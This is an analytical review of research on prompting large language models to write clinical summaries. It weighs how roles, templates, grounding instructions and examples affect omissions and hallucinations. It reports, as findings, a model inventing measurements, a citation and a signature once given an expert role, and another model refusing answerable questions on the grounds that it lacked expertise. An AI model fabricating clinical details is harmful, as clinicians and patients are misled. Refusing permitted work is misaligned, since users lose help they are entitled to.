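An item counted as accurate only if it was present and correct. The bare prompt therefore lost a point whenever the model left out the sample size, although nobody had told it to include it. The three items that improved most are details that a general summary could reasonably skip. The bare prompt already did well on the patient population and the primary outcome, and the gains there were six and eight abstracts, which could be chance.

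The results are good evidence that a model is more likely to include a fact when the prompt names it. TORTUS's rewritten prompts also suggest this, but the researchers had changed many other things too. Naming a fact didn't guarantee that the summary would report it correctly, since 14 of the 96 summaries from the engineered prompt still had a wrong sample size or none.

The figures are much weaker evidence about the instruction to output nothing for unreported items. That instruction matters only when an abstract lacks an item, and the reviewer's percentages seem to exclude those cases. The two percentages for blinding match 46 and 71 out of 77 abstracts, and neither matches a whole number out of 96. The other 19 abstracts presumably didn't mention blinding, so they would have tested the instruction by showing how often the model invented an answer.

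Four of the summaries written with the engineered prompt (4.2%) contained information that was not in the abstract. Zorcic and colleagues don't give a matching count for the bare prompt, so it is unknown whether the engineered prompt reduced hallucinations. It might even have increased them, as the structured prompt did in the military study. The instruction to output nothing may only have corrected a problem that the list of items had created.

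Leaving an item out has the same drawback as TORTUS's optional sections, because the omission could be the model's mistake. This is a small problem in a newsletter, where the reader can open the abstract, but a GP can't check a discharge summary as easily.

The researchers later checked seven items in each of 30 summaries from September and October 2025 for hallucinations. They found four errors among the 210 items: two about the comparison treatment, one about the sample size and one about the primary outcome. They didn't count missing items as errors this time, though they had counted them as inaccurate in the first check. Neither check gives a separate omission rate.

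The model's role was "a helpful physician assistant" throughout, so the role can't explain the difference between the prompts, but a change of model might. The article says that a version of GPT-3.5 wrote all the summaries up to March 2025, but the next sentence lists three models that the newsletter used in turn. The team started with the bare prompt and later switched to the engineered one, and it is unclear whether both ran on the same model.

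A trial abstract is also much easier to summarize than a patient's record. It is a few hundred words long, an editor has checked it, and it describes one study from beginning to end. Hospital records contain notes by many people who repeat and contradict each other. At Imperial College Healthcare, a London hospital group, some patients' notes were too long for GPT-4's limit of 128,000 tokens, or word fragments.

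### Fewer refusals to sign at Imperial

*Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Imperial researchers used such records to develop a prompt for discharge summaries. They worked with four junior doctors, who routinely write these documents. GPT-4 drafted two sections for 52 real hospital stays: the account of what had happened, and the plan with actions for the GP. The template followed guidelines from the Royal College of Physicians and an information standard from NHS England.

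The project's entry in HDR UK's national catalogue of health research, *Using LLMs to generate hospital discharge summaries*, includes examples of the prompts the team had in mind. One gives the model the role of a doctor looking after inpatients and lists the information to include. Another tells it to write the summary "based solely on the information documented in the patients' notes". The researchers therefore planned from the start to combine a role, a list of contents and a grounding instruction.

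The researchers tested the prompt in two rounds on one set of patients, revised it again, and then tried the final version on nine patients they had set aside. For each summary, one doctor said whether they would sign it.

| Answer | First round | Second round | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 23 | 21 | 3 |
| Yes, with minor changes | Not offered | 11 | 5 |
| No | 20 | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 43 | 39 | 9 |

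Refusals fell from 47% to 18% and then to 11%. But the share of summaries that doctors would sign without changes was 53% in the first round, 54% in the second, and only 33% in the final test.

The new answer, "yes, with minor changes", could account for much of the fall in refusals. In the first round, a doctor who found one small mistake in a good summary had to either sign it or refuse. If all 11 "minor changes" answers in the second round had been "no", 18 of the doctors' 39 answers (46%) would have been refusals. If all 11 had been "yes", the figure would have stayed at 18%.

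A second change biased the comparison against the new prompt. After the first round, each doctor picked the best case from their batch as an example for the prompt, and the team removed these four patients from the second round. If the doctors had been willing to sign all four summaries, then all 20 first-round refusals came from the other 39 patients, and refusals for those patients fell from 20 to somewhere between 7 and 18. The summaries probably improved, but by an amount that could be anything from slight to large.

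None of the improvement can be attributed to the template, because the researchers describe no version without one. Between the rounds they revised the wording of the prompt, added the four examples and removed nursing notes and other documents that the doctors considered less useful. Carenzo and colleagues attribute some of the improvement to the cleaner input but accept that changes to the prompt may also have contributed. The doctors were also judging the same patients for a second time.

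The final test included only nine patients, too few to be conclusive. One refusal in nine gives a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 43%, which covers almost the whole range of possible rates from the second round.

### Why the plan was harder

The doctors also judged whether each section was accurate and complete. Some left questions unanswered, so the totals vary.

| Section and quality | First round | Second round | Final test |
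|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stay, accurate | 38 of 42 (90%) | 35 of 37 (95%) | 7 of 9 |
| Hospital stay, complete | 39 of 43 (91%) | 37 of 39 (95%) | 8 of 9 |
| Plan, accurate | 34 of 37 (92%) | 29 of 39 (74%) | 7 of 9 |
| Plan, complete | 33 of 42 (79%) | 31 of 39 (79%) | 7 of 9 |

The account of the hospital stay improved slightly, by amounts that could easily be due to chance. The plan became no more complete, and its accuracy fell by 18 percentage points in the same round that refusals dropped. The clearest gain was in readability. Doctors rated 19 of 43 summaries clear and concise in the first round and 31 of 38 in the second. Their willingness to sign a summary may therefore depend as much on how well it reads as on whether it is right.

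The fall in the plan's accuracy could be due to chance, but there are two other possible reasons. Doctors could answer "partially" in the first round but not in the second, which would have lowered the score if the researchers had counted "partially" as a favourable answer. The team also removed existing discharge summaries from GPT-4's input, apparently after the first round. If GPT-4 had seen some of these in the first round, it could have copied the doctor's own plan, and the second round would have been a harder and fairer test.

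A more basic difficulty with plans is that doctors write down what they want done but rarely record that it was done. If a note says "request heart scan" and no later note mentions the scan, the model has to guess whether the GP still needs to arrange it. Specialists also give advice by phone that nobody documents, and two teams may leave conflicting plans for the same patient. In the second round, doctors said they would have had to consult the treating team in 9 of 37 cases because the notes were insufficient.

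A grounding instruction can't resolve this, since "arrange heart scan" is in the notes whether or not the scan has taken place. A flag for individual actions might help by letting the model write "no record that this was done", but Carenzo and colleagues don't report testing one.

The plan was also the weakest section in an earlier study from the University of California, San Francisco, *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*. Of GPT-4's summaries, 42% contained a hallucination, most often in the plan, and 47% left out something clinically relevant, mostly from the patient's history and the examination findings.

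Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* describes a later, much larger study of 1,294 hospital stays, half with a summary by GPT-4o-mini and half with a clinician's original. Twelve doctors, who didn't know which was which, would have approved 92% of the AI's summaries and 70% of the clinicians' with no more than minor changes. Some of the AI's summaries still contained incorrect information. The sample is large enough to be convincing about the system as a whole, but the researchers compared the system with clinicians and not with another prompt.

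### Past events that look current

Carenzo and colleagues report that GPT-4 found it harder to put events in order because Imperial's anonymisation process had removed dates and times from the notes. The order of events was the main problem in the San Francisco study, where Golchini and colleagues had GPT-4o write "one-liners". These are the single sentences at the top of emergency doctors' notes that give a patient's age, relevant history and reason for coming in.

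The task makes confusion about time likely. GPT-4o received the triage nurse's description of the current complaint, but all the clinical notes came from the patient's previous hospital admission. Those notes averaged about 5,600 words per patient. The model chose which of them to read, then wrote its sentence. Nearly everything it read therefore described the earlier admission as current.

Golchini and colleagues started with a prompt that contained no examples and saw two kinds of error:

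- Timeline collapse: the model presents a long-standing condition as a new problem.
- Result misattribution: the model presents an old test result as if it came from the current visit.

Suppose a woman with lifelong asthma had a clear chest X-ray during an admission in January and comes to the emergency department in March with chest pain. A model that makes both errors might write "woman with acute asthma and chest pain, chest X-ray clear". Calling the asthma acute could lead to unnecessary tests. Presenting the old X-ray as current is more dangerous, because a doctor might think she had it that day.

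As with the outdated aneurysm sizes in Basel, a grounding instruction would probably not prevent either error, because the asthma and the clear X-ray are both in the record. A reviewer would have to compare dates to notice either one. A template with separate headings for past history and current findings might help, but a one-liner has no headings.

### Examples as a remedy

The San Francisco team dealt with the problem by adding examples to the prompt. For each patient, software searched cases with the same kind of complaint and picked the three whose complaints and discharge summaries were most similar to the patient's. The prompt included these cases with the one-liners doctors wrote for them. An example such as "admitted in January for pneumonia, now with chest pain" shows the model how to separate an earlier illness from the current one, which may work better than describing the rule.

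Golchini and colleagues report that the examples substantially reduced both kinds of error but did not eliminate them. They give no error counts with or without the examples, so the size of the improvement is unknown. They also tested no other way of prompting. A simpler addition, such as a sentence saying that all the notes came from an earlier admission, might have worked as well.

Examples in a prompt can also introduce errors. In Heidelberg, Llama 3 copied sentences from randomly chosen examples. A detail copied from a closely matched patient would be harder to spot because it would usually be plausible. Imitating doctors' one-liners could also lead a model to add undocumented details, as it did with the models Jeong and colleagues trained.

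There is little other evidence that examples help. Imperial added its four examples at the same time as it changed the notes and the wording, so their effect can't be separated from those changes. *Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization*, a study of summaries that try to capture what matters personally to a patient, reports only modest gains from adding examples. The models' summaries still had little in common with the reference summaries.

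### One-liners by GPT-4o and by doctors

Golchini and colleagues then compared the final version with the one-liners that emergency doctors had written during the visits. Twenty-one emergency physicians reviewed 99 visits, with one reviewer per visit. They saw the two sentences side by side in random order, without knowing who had written which, and scored each from 1 to 5. The team had given GPT-4o a guide to medical abbreviations, partly because spelled-out terms might have revealed which sentence was the AI's.

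| Quality | GPT-4o | Doctor | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.18 | 3.40 | 0.78 (0.50 to 1.06) |
| Completeness | 3.69 | 3.25 | 0.43 (0.15 to 0.72) |
| Clinical utility | 3.88 | 3.21 | 0.67 (0.36 to 0.97) |

The reviewers preferred GPT-4o's sentence in 50 cases and the doctor's in 38, and had no preference in 11. This result is much weaker than the scores suggest. Excluding ties, GPT-4o won 56.8% of the comparisons, with a confidence interval from 46.4% to 66.7%, so the reviewers may have had no overall preference.

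As in the Spanish audit, the comparison favored the model, because reviewers checked both sentences against the notes available to GPT-4o and not against what the doctors had learned at the bedside. One reviewer preferred a doctor's sentence because it mentioned unstable vital signs, which would have been a good reason to see the patient sooner. If those were measured during the current visit, GPT-4o had no access to them.

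The researchers tried to reduce this advantage by excluding 12 of the 111 completed reviews because the doctor's sentence gave a different complaint from the one the model had received. They still consider their results a likely upper limit on GPT-4o's true lead. Some of the doctors' errors seem to have been real, though. One reviewer rejected a sentence because it described a patient as being on oxygen when she wasn't.

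Confusion about time also remained in the final version. One reviewer pointed out that the doctor's sentence and the model's both stated as fact that a patient had had a blood clot in a vein of the brain. Doctors had suspected a clot at first, but the final MRI apparently didn't show one.

Golchini and colleagues recommend three measures for use in real emergency departments: putting explicit dates in the prompt, linking the summary to the original notes, and having a doctor check every claim about timing. Adding dates seems the most promising prompt change. In Heidelberg, stating the current date reduced errors in patients' ages to at most one year. The San Francisco team could test this by labelling each note with its date and the words "previous admission" and counting timing errors with and without the labels.

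## Medical roles tested on their own

Most of the clinical studies so far either kept the role in every prompt or changed it together with other instructions. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) changed only the role and found that a single line can alter a model's decisions considerably, for better or worse. However, the models they tested sorted patients by urgency and answered health questions but did not write summaries.

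### One changed line

The researchers, from Brown University and the University of Tübingen, used five models built for medicine: four versions of HuatuoGPT-o1 and Google's MedGemma. Three versions of the prompt used a "You are a ..." line to assign the role of an emergency department physician, an emergency department nurse or a helpful assistant. A fourth had no such line. The physician role also had "bold" and "cautious" variants.

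The models worked on three sets of cases:

- 1,466 emergency department patients with a suspected stroke or transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply
- 201 routine cases
- 466 questions from patients, designed to draw out unsafe advice

For the patients in the first two sets, the model had to choose between staying at home, routine care and emergency care. Every version of this prompt included the same grounding instruction, not to speculate beyond the information provided, while the role varied.

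### Better with strokes, worse with routine cases

Compared with no role, the emergency roles raised accuracy on the 1,466 emergency cases by up to about 20 percentage points, or about 290 more correct decisions. They often lowered accuracy on the 201 routine cases, by about 10 points, or about 20 fewer correct decisions.

The role may have raised scores without making the models better at recognising strokes. Suspected stroke is normally an emergency, so "emergency care" was presumably the right answer for most of these patients. A model that chose it more often would score higher even if it was no better at telling patients apart.

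Suppose a model can give only two answers, "emergency" or "not an emergency". It ignores the patient's details and picks "emergency" at random for 60% of cases, and giving it a role raises this to 80%.

| Set of 100 patients | Correct without the role | Correct with the role |
|---|---|---|
| 90 urgent, 10 not urgent | 58 | 74 |
| 20 urgent, 80 not urgent | 44 | 32 |

The model has no medical knowledge in either case, yet the role raises accuracy by 16 points in one set and lowers it by 12 in the other. In general, if the role raises the share of "urgent" answers by d, and a share q of the patients are urgent, accuracy changes by d × (2q − 1). Accuracy therefore rises when more than half of the patients are urgent and falls when fewer than half are.

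Abdullahi and colleagues measured risk propensity, the share of all cases that a model labels as high urgency, which helps to check this explanation. Medical roles increased it by up to 21 percentage points, in the smallest HuatuoGPT model. By the formula, a shift of that size could produce a gain of 20 points if nearly all the stroke patients needed emergency care, and a loss of 10 points if about a quarter of the routine patients did. The largest shift and the largest gain may come from different models, so this shows only that their sizes are compatible.

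The other measure, risk sensitivity, is the number of patients whose urgency a model overestimated divided by the number whose urgency it underestimated. Medical roles raised this ratio by up to 0.76. This also fits a general tendency to rate patients as more urgent, but the ratio would rise too if a model simply missed fewer emergencies because it had become better at spotting them.

The drop on routine cases is better evidence for the lean toward emergency care, since a model that had only become better at judging urgency should not have done worse there. Some of the gain could still come from better judgement. To find out how much, the researchers would need to compare how often each role sent urgent and non-urgent patients to emergency care. If only the rate for urgent patients rose, the role would have improved the model's judgement.

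The emergency roles also improved calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, by about 20 points on emergency cases. This may not be a separate benefit, because if an overconfident model becomes 20 points more accurate while its confidence stays the same, its calibration error also falls by 20 points.

The researchers did not test a family doctor role, so the loss on routine cases may come from using an emergency role in the wrong setting. A family doctor role might have done better on those cases, or it might have treated too many cases as routine and missed emergencies.

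### "Cautious" did not mean cautious

Results for the bold and cautious physician roles suggest that adjectives are an unreliable way to control how a role shifts a model's attitude to risk. The largest HuatuoGPT model labelled 72% of cases as high urgency in the cautious role and 69% in the bold role. MedGemma showed the opposite order, with 85% in the cautious role and 87% in the bold role. Three of the five models were slightly more likely to choose emergency care with either adjective than with the plain physician role.

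The word "cautious" may be part of the problem because it is ambiguous. A cautious doctor could be one who sends the patient to hospital just in case, or one who avoids drastic steps on thin evidence. A model prompted with the word could likewise leave an uncertain diagnosis out of a summary or add a warning that nobody gave.

*Decomposing Persona Prompts for Simulated Clinical Reasoning* (Harada, 2026) reported more predictable results when the prompt specified what the clinician should prioritise. GPT-5.2 Pro worked through 28 invented emergency cases in Japanese, twice under each of four prompts. The prompts described a clinician who was either busy or had plenty of time, and who put either safety or efficiency first. Putting safety first added an average of 1.3 tests to the plan, and time pressure removed about one.

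Four of the cases contained a trap. In one, a patient with chest pain might have had a tear in the aorta, and an anti-clotting drug would be dangerous until a doctor had ruled that out. The busy, efficient clinician made an error of this kind in all eight attempts at these cases, while the other three clinicians made none in 24 attempts. Neither time pressure nor efficiency alone caused the errors, so testing each instruction separately would have missed the danger.

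These results come from one model and only four different traps. Harada also describes the busy safety-first role as prioritising the order of actions and explicit advice on when to return, two of the things the study scored. The model may have done better on them because the prompt named them, much as summaries of trial abstracts included more facts when the prompt listed those facts.

### Who judged the advice

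The 466 patient questions had no single correct answer, so Abdullahi and colleagues used three language models to rank the replies. On average, the models ranked replies from the medical roles higher for safety, helpfulness and factual accuracy. They often ranked the cautious physician's replies as safer than the bold physician's, so the adjective may have affected how safe the advice sounded more reliably than it affected triage decisions.

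Some results went the opposite way from the averages. On questions that invited the model to practise medicine without a licence, judges ranked one HuatuoGPT model's replies as safer and more helpful with no role than with the physician role. Agreement between the judges on individual cases was also low, with kappas between 0 and 0.1.

Three clinicians, all of whom co-wrote the paper, then compared pairs of answers without knowing which role had produced each one. When they were at least 50% confident, they preferred the medical role's answers in 77.5% of the safety comparisons and 59.2% of the comparisons of triage reasoning.

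The researchers take this as support for the language model judges on safety, but the way they chose the pairs suggests that the clinicians did not prefer the medical roles because they agreed with the judges. All the judges had favoured the medical role in half of the 50 safety pairs and the non-medical one in the other half. Clinicians who always agreed with the judges would therefore have chosen the medical role about 50% of the time. To reach 77.5%, they must have overruled the judges in roughly half or more of the pairs where the judges had favoured the non-medical answer, unless their confident answers came mostly from the other pairs.

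They agreed only moderately with each other on safety, with an average kappa of 0.43 based on just 16 responses. On reasoning quality, the paper reports low confidence in 95.9% of their responses, too many for the researchers to calculate agreement.

The 95.9% figure is hard to reconcile with the preference figures. If 95.9% of the clinicians' 149 answers about reasoning were unsure, only about six were confident, and six answers cannot split 59.2% to 40.8%. The figure may instead be the share of cases in which at least one clinician was unsure, since 47 of 49 cases is 95.9%. Either way, the clinicians' views are weak evidence that a medical role improves a model's reasoning.

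### Exam questions and seizures

If a role mainly changes how readily a model treats a case as urgent, it should make little difference where urgency is irrelevant. *Dissecting Role Cognition in Medical LLMs via Neuronal Ablation* (Liang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) tested roles on multiple-choice questions, mostly from medical exams. It compared seven doctor roles, ranging from medical student to expert, with a plain request and with an irrelevant sentence, using six models. Accuracy with and without a role differed by no more than two points on two of the three question sets, and hardly at all on the third. GPT-4o did slightly better on American licensing questions as a medical student (80.2%) than as an expert doctor (78.2%).

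Liang and colleagues also switched off the internal units that responded most strongly to each role in three of the models, then measured how far accuracy fell. It fell by about the same amount whichever role they used. They found no sign that an expert role activates a separate, more expert way of reasoning, and concluded that roles mainly change style.

The triage results show that roles can also change decisions. The two studies are compatible if a role makes a model more likely to give certain answers without adding knowledge. A shift toward recommending urgent care can change many triage decisions, but it doesn't help to identify the right nerve or enzyme. The studies also used different models, which could explain some of the difference in results.

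A specialist role seemed to help in *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives* by Dani, Prakash and colleagues (2026). The models read descriptions of 1,269 seizures and estimated which of seven brain regions each had started in. Performance varied by 13.7% depending on the role, and models that impersonated clinical experts were more accurate and more confident.

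This result is less encouraging for summaries than it looks, because clinical experts who read the models' reasoning found that some correct answers rested on invented knowledge and inaccurate citations. Such an answer still counts as correct in a diagnostic test, but the invented reason would be a hallucination in a summary, and greater confidence could make it harder to notice.

### From triage to summaries

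A model must weigh the details of a record both to judge how urgent a case is and to choose what to keep in a summary, so a role that shifts the first decision could plausibly shift the second. In the invented telephone consultation about a cough, a model given the role of an emergency physician might keep the advice to ring back if breathless but drop the fact that the man cares for his wife, while one given the role of a family doctor might keep both. The choice of role would then affect omissions, and the best role would depend on who will read the summary.

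A grounding instruction probably wouldn't prevent this, since every fact the model kept would still come from the record. In the triage study, the roles changed the models' decisions despite such an instruction.

The gains in accuracy are much harder to apply to summaries. A model has to infer the correct triage category because it isn't written in the patient's record, but in a summary, more inference may mean more hallucinations. Abdullahi and colleagues' judges assessed factual accuracy against general medical knowledge rather than a source record, so a medically correct statement could pass even if it had nothing to do with the patient. The results therefore don't support the Heidelberg team's belief that the role made their discharge letters more accurate.

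A bias towards urgency could introduce errors. "Ring back if breathless" might become "go to hospital if breathless", which is sensible advice but not what the doctor said. None of these studies tested whether this happens.

### An early comparison on X-ray reports

One early study, *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* (Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues, 2023), compared roles on a summarisation task. GPT-3.5 condensed the findings of chest X-ray reports into a short conclusion, using a prompt with no role, one with "You are an expert medical professional" and one with "You are a mystical wizard in Middle Earth".

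The table gives four scores, each out of 100, for similarity to the radiologist's conclusion. BLEU and ROUGE-L compare wording, BERTScore compares meaning, and MEDCON compares the medical concepts mentioned.

| Role | BLEU | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | MEDCON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4 | 34.3 | 90.2 | 30.7 |
| Medical expert | 11.1 | 35.5 | 90.5 | 35.5 |
| Wizard | 4.3 | 27.8 | 89.7 | 28.5 |

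The medical role scored highest on every measure, but its lead over no role was small except on MEDCON. The wizard role scored much lower on wording, which shows that an unsuitable role can do harm but is little evidence for the value of a suitable one. The researchers also tested different levels of randomness in GPT-3.5's word choice on the same collection of reports, and BLEU never rose above 4.9. Some other difference between the two tests must have affected that score far more than the medical role did.

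More medical training didn't guarantee better summaries either. Med-Alpaca, a version of the Alpaca model with extra training on medical questions and answers, did worse than the original on the study's summarisation tasks.

Van Veen and colleagues then used the medical role in their standard prompt. In the main part of the study, physicians found invented information in 5% of GPT-4's summaries and 12% of those written by medical experts. A later scoping review, *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, questions whether the study's design supports its claim that models can outperform experts. There is no matching count for summaries generated without the role, so its effect on these error rates is unknown.

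The role comparison measured only how closely GPT-3.5's output matched the radiologists' conclusions, which had faults. *Clinical Text Summarization* (2023), another version of the paper, explains that some conclusions referred to earlier scans that the model had never received, with phrases such as "not significantly changed from prior". A role that made GPT-3.5 write more like a radiologist could have raised its score by leading it to add such a phrase.

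## The same task with and without an expert role

None of the clinical studies tested a role in the simplest way, which is to write the same clinical summaries with and without it and count the errors. The closest test is in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026), where eight models answered about 1,340 everyday requests both with and without a role. With the role, most models gave more expert answers, but every model broke more of the explicit constraints in the requests.

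### One request in two versions

The researchers searched two public collections of chatbot conversations for ones in which a user had given the model both a role and a substantial task. They then rewrote each request with and without the role. One pair was for Python code to detect and prevent sepsis in patients with brain and spinal cord injuries, and only one version included the phrase "as a data scientist".

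Each request also contained one to three constraints that a program could check, worded identically in both versions. They included a ban on commas, an exact number of sentences, a required keyword and a fixed closing phrase. An answer counted as correct only if it met every constraint.

For other qualities, a language model wrote three to seven yes-or-no questions about each request, using the version without the role, and judged both answers by them. The share of questions an answer passed became a score from 1 to 5. Expert depth included priorities, trade-offs and unusual cases. Non-fabrication covered whether the answer gave specifics, such as statistics, citations or institution names, that the conversation did not support. Three people who marked 100 pairs agreed with the model well on expert depth and moderately on non-fabrication.

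The table shows the percentage of answers that met all their constraints, and how much the two scores changed when the researchers added a role. The paper reports these changes as a percentage of the maximum score of 5.

| Model | Constraints met, no role | Constraints met, role | Change in expert depth | Change in non-fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 76.9 | 52.4 | +19.81 | −2.45 |
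| Qwen3.5 9B | 80.3 | 53.4 | +18.45 | −1.60 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 80.3 | 53.2 | +19.61 | +0.05 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 84.5 | 55.6 | +19.27 | −0.67 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4 | 58.3 | +7.70 | +0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.9 | 58.0 | −0.22 | −0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.4 | 60.1 | +10.54 | −1.59 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.0 | 58.9 | +1.02 | −0.84 |

### More broken constraints

Accuracy on the constraints fell by 17 to 30 points when the models were given an expert role, with the average dropping from 82% to 56%. For Gemini 3 Flash, the share of answers that broke a constraint almost quadrupled, from 10.6% to 39.9%. This is the study's most reliable result, because a program checked the answers, so no judge's preferences could affect it. Answers with a role were also longer, which gave the models more chances to break a rule, but adjusting for length barely changed the estimated effect.

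The largest drops were for constraints that apply throughout the text or dictate part of its wording: required and forbidden words, the number of times a word appears, length limits and fixed endings. The drops were smaller for titles and section labels, but Ji and colleagues give no percentages for each type, so it is unclear how much smaller.

They suggest that a role brings conventions for a good answer, and that these compete with the user's rules. In one example, the user wanted a search pattern for finding a "13th month" salary in German text and banned commas from the response. Without a role, the model returned only the pattern. As an "analyst", it added an introduction, a note and some examples, with four commas in total. In the note, it pointed out that the pattern had no commas, as instructed, so it had applied the ban to the pattern but not to its explanation.

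### Expert depth and longer answers

Expert depth improved significantly with an expert role in six of the eight models. In the sepsis example, the answer without a role described a generic prediction method. The answer written in the role of a data scientist included a warning that giving a lot of fluid, a standard treatment for sepsis, can be dangerous after a brain injury because the brain may swell. The depth score rose from 1.0 without the role to 4.2 with it.

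Much of the average gain came from longer answers. For the four Qwen models together, expert depth rose by 0.97 points on the five-point scale, but by only 0.46 among pairs of answers of similar length. The gain was 0.36 in a regression that adjusted for length. Longer answers can be better, but a clinical summary has to be short.

The measured gain in depth also depended on the requests and the judge. The researchers had four language models judge the same 200 pairs of answers from the largest Qwen model. The gain was 0.35 points by the main judge's scores and 0.05 by Claude Opus 4.8's. Across all the requests, the main judge's scores had shown a gain of 0.96 for this model, so the size of the benefit is much less certain than its direction.

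For some models, the expert role brought little benefit to offset the broken constraints. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers gained no depth and became less complete and less usable. Llama 3.3's score for following the constraints fell 30 points, and its gain in depth could be due to chance.

### Did the role lead to more invention?

According to the paper's abstract, roles increase "unsupported real-world specificity", but the changes in the table are small. Non-fabrication fell significantly in five models, hardly changed in two and rose significantly in GPT-5.4. The largest fall was in the smallest Qwen model, whose answers passed about 88% of the checklist questions with a role and 91% without one.

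Three other results in the paper bear on the stronger wording:

- When a judge compared the two answers directly, it preferred the one with the role on non-fabrication in only 22% to 36% of comparisons. The researchers don't say whether the judge could declare a tie. If it could, a share below 50% need not mean that the role usually lost.
- All four judges of the 200 pairs found a fall, but its size ranged from 0.02 to 0.20 points. The main judge's estimate was the smallest, so the table may understate the problem.
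- In the Qwen models, the fall disappeared once the researchers adjusted for length.

The evidence therefore suggests that a role slightly increases invention, mainly by making answers longer. The extra inventions are still a harm of using a role, since the role caused the extra length. A strict length limit might prevent them, but length limits were among the constraints that models with a role broke most often.

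In one extreme case, a user asked for a long, detailed case study of a named woman with hip and back problems, including references to images. Without a role, the model refused because the images did not exist. When given the role of "medical researcher", it wrote the case study and invented hip measurements, a journal article and the signature of a hospital department head. Its non-fabrication score fell from 5.0 to 2.6, while its expert depth score rose from 1.0 to 5.0. The invented details would probably make the document more convincing to a doctor.

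The example also shows a weakness of the score, which gives a refusal full marks for non-fabrication even though the user receives nothing.

### What this could mean for clinical prompts

Templates, grounding instructions and requests to flag missing information are explicit constraints. If an expert role makes a model less likely to follow them, it could increase hallucinations and omissions even without adding false information itself.

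The risk may differ between the template, the grounding instruction and the flag. A template consists mostly of headings, and section labels were among the constraints that held up better. A grounding instruction resembles a forbidden word, because the model has to follow it in every sentence. A flag resembles a required phrase, but the model must first detect that something is missing. A note written with a role might therefore have all the right headings but more unsupported statements under them, which a reviewer who checked only the format would miss.

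Clinical prompts also contain more rules than these requests did. If every constraint were equally likely to fail, independently of the others, the average results would imply that models obeyed each one about 88% of the time without a role and 67% with one. Given five such constraints, models would obey all of them about half the time without a role and about one time in seven with one.

This calculation shows how quickly small failures add up, but it probably overstates the danger for summaries. The scoring was all or nothing, so one stray comma counted as a failure. By that standard, a note with 29 supported sentences and one unsupported one would fail a grounding instruction, but a doctor might find it useful after a correction. TORTUS's best prompts combined a role with a grounding instruction and led to few hallucinations, so adding a role doesn't make the instruction useless.

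The tasks were also very different from clinical summarisation. Most of the tested constraints concerned form, such as punctuation and word counts, while a grounding instruction concerns meaning. The models had no source record to summarise and had to supply most of the content themselves. An expert role encourages them to do that, so it may have conflicted with the constraints more than it would if they had a transcript. A transcript could also make the conflict worse if the model treats it as a starting point for expert comment, and nobody has tested which is true.

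The study also does not show that expertise was the cause, because the researchers did not test an irrelevant sentence in place of the role. Irrelevant sentences can lower accuracy. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave nine models personas with only a name or a favourite colour, and accuracy on questions with fixed answers fell by almost 30 points in the worst case.

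### Experts on hard questions

An expert role might still be worth using if it made the model more accurate, even if the model sometimes failed to follow instructions. Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) note in *Playing Pretend* that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all published advice or sample prompts that assign expert roles. The researchers tested whether such roles improve accuracy, using six models from OpenAI and Google and two sets of hard multiple-choice questions: 198 at doctoral level in biology, physics and chemistry, and 300 in engineering, law and chemistry. Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt.

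No expert role reliably improved accuracy on the science questions, even when the expertise matched the subject. On the other question set, five of the six models showed no significant gain from any expert role. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gained, for example, about nine percentage points as an engineering expert. The newer Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such gain, so Basil and colleagues treat the result as specific to one model.

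Giving Gemini 2.5 Flash a role from an unrelated field caused a different problem. It declined to answer in an average of 10.6 out of 25 attempts, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise. A model given the role of a surgeon might similarly neglect a patient's psychiatric history, though the study did not test this.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues found somewhat more support for expert roles. Across 27 tasks, including health questions, each model did as well or better with an expert role in at least 78% of tasks. But the clearest gains came from roles that another model had written for the individual question, such as an expert in Minoan civilization for a question about the Minoans, and these roles also give the model a hint about the topic. Fixed roles such as "expert in biology" had no significant effect on average, and a clinical product that uses one role for thousands of patients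 is closer to a fixed role.

Hariprasad's *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) tested five small models on medical questions using five prompt styles, one of which told the model to answer as a practising physician. The physician prompt lowered every model's accuracy. On questions from the American medical licensing exam, the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini fell by 21.5 percentage points.

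The drop may come from the answer format rather than worse medical knowledge. Hariprasad cut off every answer after ten tokens and searched it for a letter from A to D, so a model that began with "As a practising physician, I would" could run out of space before giving one. Across all five styles, about 105 of Phi-3 Mini's 1,000 answers to these questions (10.5%) contained no valid letter. The model gave 43 fewer correct answers with the role, so answers without a valid letter could in principle explain the whole loss. If they do, this is another case of a role making a model worse at following a constraint.

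### Tasks that gain and tasks that lose

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, propose that a role improves what a model learned when its developers trained it to follow instructions, such as tone, format and refusing harmful requests, but interferes with what it learned earlier from large amounts of text, such as facts. On a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a role to 68.0% with a role of a few words and 66.3% with a long description.

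They also used 80 open questions in eight categories and had another language model mark the answers out of 10. The scores they highlight rose by 0.65 for extracting information from a text and by 0.60 for science and technology, and fell by 0.65 for coding. Writing scores also rose.

Extraction is the category closest to clinical summaries, but its gain was not consistent across the five models in the researchers' full results. With an expert role, extraction scores rose in two models and fell in three, and writing scores rose in only one. Each category had only ten questions, and all five models were small by current standards.

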